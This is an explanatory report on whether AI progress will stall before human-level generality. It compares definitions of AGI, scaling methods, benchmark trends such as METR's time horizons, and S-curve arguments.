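# Will progress toward artificial general intelligence stall before human-level generality?

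## What the question asks and how today's AI is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could match people across most or all kinds of mental work. Several companies are trying to build it. A machine that could do the job of a good researcher in any field, and run in many thousands of copies at once, might help end diseases that medicine cannot yet cure and make clean energy plentiful. Some researchers expect such a machine within a few years. Others expect progress to flatten before then, leaving systems that excel at some tasks but cannot do others.

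Both expectations made headlines within ten days in November 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered a finding from Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI that scaling is hitting limits. Scaling means improving AI models by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Nine days later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI, far beyond human ability, may come as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop.

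The two outcomes call for different plans. A health ministry that expects general AI by 2030 might build laboratories and trial capacity to test many machine-made drug candidates. If it expects a plateau, it would do better to train more human researchers and buy specialized tools for them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. (Language models drafted most of the text for RAND, an American policy research organization, and the researchers checked it.) Government staff who understand AI and can test it are useful on any timetable. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense mainly if it is far off. A government that prepares too late may face dangerous AI abilities without safeguards,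 while one that acts too early may burden small firms with compliance costs and take money from present problems.

### The terms

Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is competent or even superhuman at some kinds of task but cannot do the rest. The systems now in dispute are much broader. A single model can write software, translate, summarize a report and answer chemistry questions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, calls such systems "general-purpose AI", a term easily confused with AGI. A general-purpose system handles a variety of tasks, but there may still be whole kinds of work that only people can do, and it remains narrow AI in the sense above as long as there are.

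Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or quickly learn to do, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. Today's systems have uneven abilities, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 leading models answered expert-level science questions but still miscounted the objects in a picture. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. Other writers set different thresholds, and forecasts vary with the threshold used.

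A stall, or plateau, would mean that the best general-purpose systems stop improving, or improve so little that they don't reach human-level generality for decades. In a slowdown, they would keep improving, but more slowly.

### Stopping, slowing and falling short

People who say that AI is hitting a wall may mean that progress stops, that it slows, or that it continues but never reaches human-level generality. They often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

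If progress had stopped, several new models in a row, trained with more computing power than the models they replaced, would do no better on fresh tests. The tests must be fresh because scores on an old test level off as models approach its maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, against roughly 90 percent for human experts. Sarma and colleagues note that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. This plateau reflects the limits of the exam, since models kept improving on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by research mathematicians. The best systems scored under 2 percent at its release in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25 percent a year later.

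Telling whether progress is slowing requires a measure that can keep rising. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, requires a little over seven doublings. That would take just over four years if each doubling took seven months, and about eight and a half years if each took fourteen. The slower pace would matter a great deal to anyone making plans, but it would not by itself put month-long tasks out of reach.

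*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, tests whether the pace of AI progress has changed. Epoch AI fitted rival curves to four measures of ability and checked which curve best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures, including the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is evidence against a slowdown already being under way when Epoch AI ran the analysis. It is weaker evidence about the future, since one good change of method can produce a burst of progress that later fades.

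Rising spending can also hide a slowdown. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Abilities might improve steadily each year while each improvement costs far more than the last, and the slowdown would then become visible only when companies stopped raising their budgets. Detecting a slowdown therefore requires tracking spending as well as test scores.

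The possibility of falling short is harder to test. Sarma and colleagues separate whether the current trend continues from "whether the trajectory is pointed at the right destination". People on both sides of the dispute over destination expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so higher scores would do little to settle it. The behavior of models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more would be more telling. If these models could reliably handle problems unlike anything in their training data, work out cause and effect, and keep a long chain of steps together, the case that current methods suffice would be much stronger. The case that current methods lack something essential would gain support if the models stayed brittle. But nobody yet has a good way to tell real generalization from skilled filling-in between familiar examples.

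Jaggedness also makes the distance to AGI hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains. Most jobs can be done without fluency in rare languages, but few can be done without the ability to learn on the job. It is therefore consistent to expect AI to settle mathematical questions that no human could and still fall short of generality for decades.

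None of these claims is about how widely people use AI. An ability may first exist inside one company, then spread into products, and only later change the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They add that software spreads much faster than wiring, so AI may not have the same lag. The headline above Constantin's article, that AI "is not yet paying its way", is about financial returns, which can be poor while the technology improves quickly. Poor returns could still cause a stall. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the investments don't produce revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which would take away one of the main sources of recent gains.

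### How a current system is made

Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the model pick out the parts of its input that matter most for the piece it is processing.

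Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, along with images and other data, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. The model then learns to predict the data, for instance the next fragment of a sentence, over billions or trillions of examples. The task sounds trivial, but good prediction rewards a great deal of knowledge: a model that has picked up some chemistry will guess the end of a chemistry textbook's sentence better than one that has not. The work occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Companies pay such sums partly because prediction error has fallen in a regular way as models, data and compute have grown. (Compute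 is the field's word for computing work, or for the chips that do it.)

Pretraining yields a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task. Developers may then train it further on selected examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the outputs by checking a final answer or running the code, so the model can practice on a vast number of problems without a person looking at any of them.

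Many kinds of work have no such checker. A business strategy or a scientific hypothesis may take years to prove good or bad, and even then experts may disagree. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence for the benefits of reasoning techniques came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would carry over to other fields. Much of the debate about whether AI will fall short of human-level generality depends on this question. If skill learned on checkable problems transfers widely, the lack of checkers elsewhere matters less. If it doesn't, AI could keep improving for years mainly in the subjects that computers can grade.

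A trained model can also do better when it uses more compute to answer, which is called inference compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and correctly answered coffee. A small research model named s1 scored substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more compute for each answer. A trained model's ability therefore depends partly on how much the user is willing to spend on each answer.

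Finally, developers wrap the model in software, called scaffolding, that lets it act as an agent. The user gives a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as searching the web or editing a file. The software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model reads before proposing the next step. Long tasks are hard for agents because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, will complete a hundred-step task only about 37 percent of the time. Agents can recover from some errors, but Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which a pop-up advertisement was enough to derail an agent.

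Companies now use agents heavily in their own research. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August, agents took a growing part in building and running experiments but still rarely did high-level planning.

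Developers can improve a system through pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute or scaffolding. Since early 2025, more of the gains have come from the methods that follow pretraining, though larger pretraining runs have continued to help. A report that scaling is hitting limits may apply to only one of these methods. Progress would stall only if all of them stopped producing gains at about the same time and nothing new replaced them. Today's systems also have limited ability to learn after release, because a model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again. An agent can keep notes, but it does not learn from a month on a project the way an employee learns from a month in a new job. Developers are trying to close this gap.

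### The state of AI in December 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not solve mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. Later that year, an internal model at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI does much less well on ordinary work. On November 21, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on benchmarks (standardized tests) with data that OpenAI and Google had released about real work inside the companies. For September 1, Naam's benchmark-based estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which works out to real tasks of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios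 probably exaggerate the gap, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from an index of test scores and describes the best models available anywhere, which may not be the ones the two companies were measuring. When Naam compared like with like, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also considers the objection that some tasks in the company data may be impossible. This would shrink the ratios further, but such tasks would have to be very common to account for a thirtyfold difference.

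## What would count as human-level generality

Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is over what "general" means. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company says the model likely marks the onset of AGI. On November 24, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called GPT-6 narrow because "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

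The term "artificial general intelligence" has had two meanings almost from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 as the title for a book that put more weight on learning to solve new problems. Later definitions mostly follow one of these two ideas.

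### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition Sarma and colleagues use for RAND is similar but easier to meet, because it requires systems only to match people and doesn't mention autonomy. A system that matched people at most work but needed an expert to set up every task could meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's.

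Neither definition specifies how to count "most". An AI that could do 60 percent of the tasks in every job could do most tasks but no complete job. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, doesn't count at all. When machines do something cheaply, people pay less for it, so the work that stays valuable is increasingly the work machines can't do. Unless the value of work is measured in a fixed reference year, AI could keep advancing and never reach "most".

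OpenAI doesn't seem to apply its own definition of AGI strictly. The company isn't officially calling GPT-6 Astra AGI, although Brockman personally thinks "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Brockman has described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggers anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly once considered a financial threshold of $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects such thresholds because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

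The group AI Impacts sets a much higher bar in its surveys of AI researchers. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues describe as machines outperforming humans at every task. They also quote an older survey definition of the same term, which requires machines to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. No person could meet the "every task" definition, since nobody is both a leading surgeon and a leading translator.

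Respondents to the same surveys also estimated when labor would be fully automated. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for every task and 2116 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues take full automation to require that businesses use the machines. If respondents read the question that way, part of the gap reflects their expectations about adoption.

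### Definitions based on the mind

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a list of tasks is the wrong measure of intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a chosen task, so that skill may be poor evidence of how the system would handle something new. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure is roughly the difficulty of generalizing to a task, divided by the prior knowledge and experience the system needed, and averaged over a range of tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten matches and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

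Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system hasn't seen. Broad generalization covers a whole family of tasks, including situations the designers didn't foresee. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks in many fields, and Chollet reserves "generality" for extreme generalization across the range of things humans do.

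This definition does not take into account what a system can already do. A superb learner that had not yet learned anything would count as highly intelligent, even though it could not yet do anything useful. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

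Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this with a test based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. The test scores ten abilities out of 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 for general knowledge, but only 4 for working memory, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The test leaves out the specialist know-how of particular professions, so a system could score 100 without being able to practise tax law well.

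Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that penalize weak abilities more heavily, and the results depend heavily on which average is used. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's one zero would reduce its overall score from 57 to 0.

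Burnell and colleagues propose a somewhat different list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that lags behind people in even one faculty, they write, cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Many ordinary adults would fail this test of human generality. If the faculties were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger.

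### Levels, indicators and jagged profiles

A single pass mark also doesn't show how far a system has come. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed a set of levels, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. An "Expert" system performs at the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system better than everyone. Systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. Breadth is rated separately, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso system.

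Morris and colleagues classify a system as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds "a wide range" vague. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two categories, narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. Today's models don't fit comfortably into either category, which is a good reason to prefer degrees.

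The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to measure breadth directly, using nine indicators that each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human-level performance. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes possible futures using these indicators. The table gives the ratings for late 2024 and for three imagined versions of 2030.

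| Indicator | Late 2024 | "Digital-Only AI" | "Progress Accelerates" | "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
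| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The late-2024 column is two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. A deeper weakness of the scale is that one number can cover very uneven abilities. Hobbs and colleagues point out that leading systems excel at processing and retrieving large volumes of data but largely lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training. The score of 3 for knowledge, learning and memory combines this strength and this weakness.

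Results also depend on which skills the testers include under each heading. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports that social cognition is among the strongest abilities of the models it covers and planning is among the weakest. The OECD's low rating for social interaction probably reflects a broader test, which includes dealing with several people at once in person.

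The description of AI as jagged comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, recounted in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). AI improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. It is hard to tell from outside where AI will fail, and a small change in phrasing can turn a success into a failure.

People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant physicist may be a hopeless manager and still have general intelligence. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people differ from current models in how they deal with their weaknesses. A student who gets a D on a midterm can notice the problem and work harder, while current models often fail to notice, or fail in ways a colleague wouldn't expect. A system can therefore have gaps and still be general, but gaps that remain after it has run into them many times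 are much stronger evidence against generality.

### A prize-winning mathematician that cannot edit video

GPT-6 can't do Patel's video editing, and its lack of a body doesn't explain why, because editing is desk work. An editor watches hours of footage, chooses what to keep, and after a few weeks knows which jokes the host will want to cut. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are held back in real jobs because they are weak at learning on the job, and editing requires a lot of that learning.

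Patel's example does not by itself show whether AI meets the definitions based on "most economically valuable work". Very few people earn a living by proving famous conjectures, so winning a Millennium Prize would add almost nothing to the share of work AI can do, and failing at one profession subtracts very little. The answer depends on whether video editing is typical of other work. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 test of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the output of leading AI systems as good as or better than human output 47.6 percent of the time. Patel thinks AI is still worse than humans at almost everything. Both can be true, because much of a job consists of working out what the task is, and the tasks in the test were already specified. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google also suggests this gap between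 test results and performance on the job.

If AGI must outperform people at every task, Patel's model does not qualify. Neither would a model that could do everything except edit video, so this definition is a poor guide to how close anyone is to AGI.

Under Chollet's definition, solving an open problem shows real generalization. Developers are often suspected of supplying the skill behind an impressive AI result through training data, but nobody could have supplied the solution to an open problem, so the system must have handled something new to both its developers and itself. This is still generalization within one field, and at most what Chollet calls broad generalization. The system's failure at video editing is evidence that it lacks the extreme kind.

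The test by Hendrycks and colleagues gives no extra points for solving a Millennium Prize problem, because its mathematics section stops at calculus. GPT-5 already scored all 10 points in that section. But it scored zero in long-term memory storage, which includes the ability an editor needs to remember a client's corrections and keep applying them. Although Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for GPT-6, a model with the shortcoming Patel describes would lose points for memory storage. On Morris and colleagues' proposed scale, the same model could be Superhuman in mathematics and still only Emerging as a general system.

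The definitions based on cognitive abilities therefore support Patel's view, and they also show which abilities are missing. Under the work-based definitions, the question remains open until someone counts the jobs AI can do.

### All desk work and no physical work

A system might be able to do everything a person does at a computer, including Patel's editing, but not fix a tap or bathe a patient. Under OpenAI's and RAND's definitions, whether it counted as AGI would depend on how much of the economy's valuable work is done at a computer. The same system might qualify in a country of banks and software firms but not in one of farms and mines. It would not meet the AI Impacts definitions.

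Hendrycks and colleagues don't require physical abilities for AGI, because they want to measure the mind and not its limbs or sensors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that they started from a list of sixteen human abilities and dropped six, including smell, touch and control of the body. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Morris and colleagues don't require physical abilities either, but in their scheme such abilities make a system more general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

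The OECD indicators lead to the opposite conclusion, since AGI in the table above requires a 5 for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. The taxonomy from Burnell and colleagues falls in between, because it includes control of a body or robot as one small part of a faculty called generation.

There are decent arguments both for and against counting physical skills as part of human-level generality. A person with total paralysis can be a great physicist, and it would be absurd to call that person's intelligence narrow. But handling objects in a cluttered room takes perception and planning as well as good motors. If a system had a capable robot body and still couldn't learn to load a dishwasher, the failure would be cognitive. Chollet's approach suggests distinguishing a lack of intelligence from the lack of a body by giving the system a robot and seeing how quickly it learns to use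 it.

If AGI means matching people across most or all kinds of mental work, the desk worker qualifies but Patel's prize-winning mathematician does not. This seems the most useful definition for judging whether AI progress will stall, because robots could lag for reasons of hardware and cost that have little to do with intelligence.

### Moving the bar and counting skills

Critics of AI often raise the standard after a machine meets it, which researchers call the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how, each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. If the standard rises with every success, "AI will never be general" is true by definition and isn't a forecast.

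The effect was visible again in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* faults Huang for never defining the term. It also faults Marcus for using ten requirements from a bet instead of the Hendrycks definition, which he helped write, since several of those requirements look more like tests for superintelligence.

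In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports a related complaint from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, so by that standard AGI arrived years ago.

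Chollet partly defends critics who changed their tests for general intelligence after machines passed them. When a person plays excellent chess, we infer general intelligence because the player must have learned the game using abilities that apply to other tasks. A chess program may have reached the same skill using methods that don't. On this view, critics were right to discount the program but wrong to have picked chess as the test.

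Taken too far, this defense would let a critic dismiss any success. Chollet's own test illustrates the problem. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that models struggled with the first version for several years but have now nearly mastered it, and that second and third versions have followed. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, so a new test does not by itself mean that the standard has changed. *PotARCin* also raises the reasonable question of whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones. But a critic who rejects every test once AI passes it should say in advance which result would count.

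The opposite error is to mistake a large stock of skills for generality. Chollet argues that adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't prevent this, because developers know the tasks beforehand and can train for them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe workarounds with a similar effect, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a programmer can paste an entire project into a model's input every time, so that the model seems to remember it. This works for an afternoon but scales badly to jobs that build up weeks of context.

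Workarounds aren't always cheating, though. People use notebooks and search engines too, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems together with their built-in tools, provided the people in the comparison have the same ones. For an employer, a big enough stock of skills may be all that matters, at least until the work changes. The system then needs new skills, and how much data and money it takes to add them becomes the test of whether it was general. (Some researchers believe current methods cannot learn efficiently enough to pass.)

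### One future, several verdicts

Suppose AI reaches the "Progress Accelerates" column of the OECD table by 2030 and then stops improving for thirty years. It matches people in language, problem solving, learning and the other non-physical abilities, but its robots remain slightly less capable than people. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say that AGI arrived before progress stalled. Progress would have stalled just short of AGI under the OECD's own version of it and under the AI Impacts definitions.

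Hobbs and colleagues describe a less capable variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI gets better at coding, proving theorems and supporting medical diagnosis but cannot combine tasks to pursue a larger goal. They classify this as a stall, and so would Patel. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI came with language models, would have to say that progress levelled off after reaching AGI. A chemist whose design tools improved every year might not notice a stall.

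Two forecasters can therefore agree about what machines will be built before 2060 and still disagree about whether AI will stall before AGI. Both might expect software to take over all office work by 2035, but expect no robot to be able to rewire an old house for at least a generation. If one defines AGI by office work alone and the other also requires physical work, the first will forecast AGI by 2035 and the second will say it is at least a generation away.

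## Exponential curves, S-curves and earlier plateaus

One popular argument for a stall applies under any definition of AGI. Its premises are that AI ability has grown exponentially, that nothing grows exponentially forever, and that a curve that starts out exponential eventually bends into an S-curve (or sigmoid). On this view, AI ability will flatten too, and anyone who extends today's trend all the way to general AI overlooks this.

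Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI ability has grown exponentially.
2. No exponential growth lasts forever.
3. Growth that runs into a limit slows gradually and levels off.
4. AI will level off below human-level generality.

Exponential growth eventually ends. An epidemic slows because the virus runs out of people to infect, and AI companies will at some point run out of chips, power or money. Growth levels off gradually in many processes, but not all. An animal population can outgrow its food supply and crash, and technological progress that has levelled off can resume when engineers switch to a different technology.

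Whether AI ability has grown exponentially depends on the measure, and progress can look exponential on one and flat on another without an error in either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which one more point always means the same improvement, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Scores on an exam such as MMLU level off near the maximum even if models keep improving. Time horizons have no maximum, but going from one minute to two may be a much smaller achievement than going from one month to two, or a larger one.

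People who make the argument usually leave out the premise that AI will level off below human-level generality, although the argument depends mostly on it. An S-curve can flatten at any height. An epidemic may end after infecting a twentieth of a town or nearly everyone in it. Even if AI progress will flatten, concluding that it will do so before AGI requires evidence about the height of the ceiling, and the shape of the curve so far is a poor source of that evidence.

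### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here x is the growing quantity, t is time, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the time when x reaches half the ceiling. The proportional growth rate of x is r(1 − x/K). This is 99 percent of the exponential rate when x is at 1 percent of the ceiling, 90 percent at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50 percent at half the ceiling. The halfway mark is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper.

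Suppose an AI's time horizon is two hours today. If it has grown exponentially, doubling every seven months, it was about 37 minutes a year ago. If it has instead followed a logistic curve with the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 20 hours, it was about 39 minutes. No existing test could detect that difference. Three years from now, though, the exponential curve reaches 71 hours and the logistic curve only 16.

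METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time-horizon data, partly because small differences in the early data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also says that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. This is only weak evidence against a ceiling ten times higher than today's level, because growth toward such a ceiling would hardly have slowed yet.

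### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. In the original collection, they ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It estimates the times for tasks without reliable attempts.

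Each AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons. The horizons describe how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works on them, and the agent often finishes several times faster than a person would.

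A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly, so this figure is only a rough indication of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. GPT-5's reliability also varies among tasks of similar length, so a horizon of about two hours doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

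These are some of the 50% horizons since 2019:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
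| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newest value comes from an update published on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays it from a report in The Information. The update uses a new set of tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

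The doubling time has become shorter, so progress on this measure has not slowed. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the period since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. The latest figure, according to Faisal, is about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

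### How far to trust the trend

The longest time horizons are based on the weakest data. METR's January task collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update contains much longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

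In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

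The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth before 2025 probably looks more impressive than it was. The growth since GPT-5 has all been above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with length, so this distortion can't explain it.

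A larger problem for anyone interested in general AI is that the tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an employee who knows the project could do. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

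The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR placed every model "clearly below the bar" for designing evaluations a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a useful trend.

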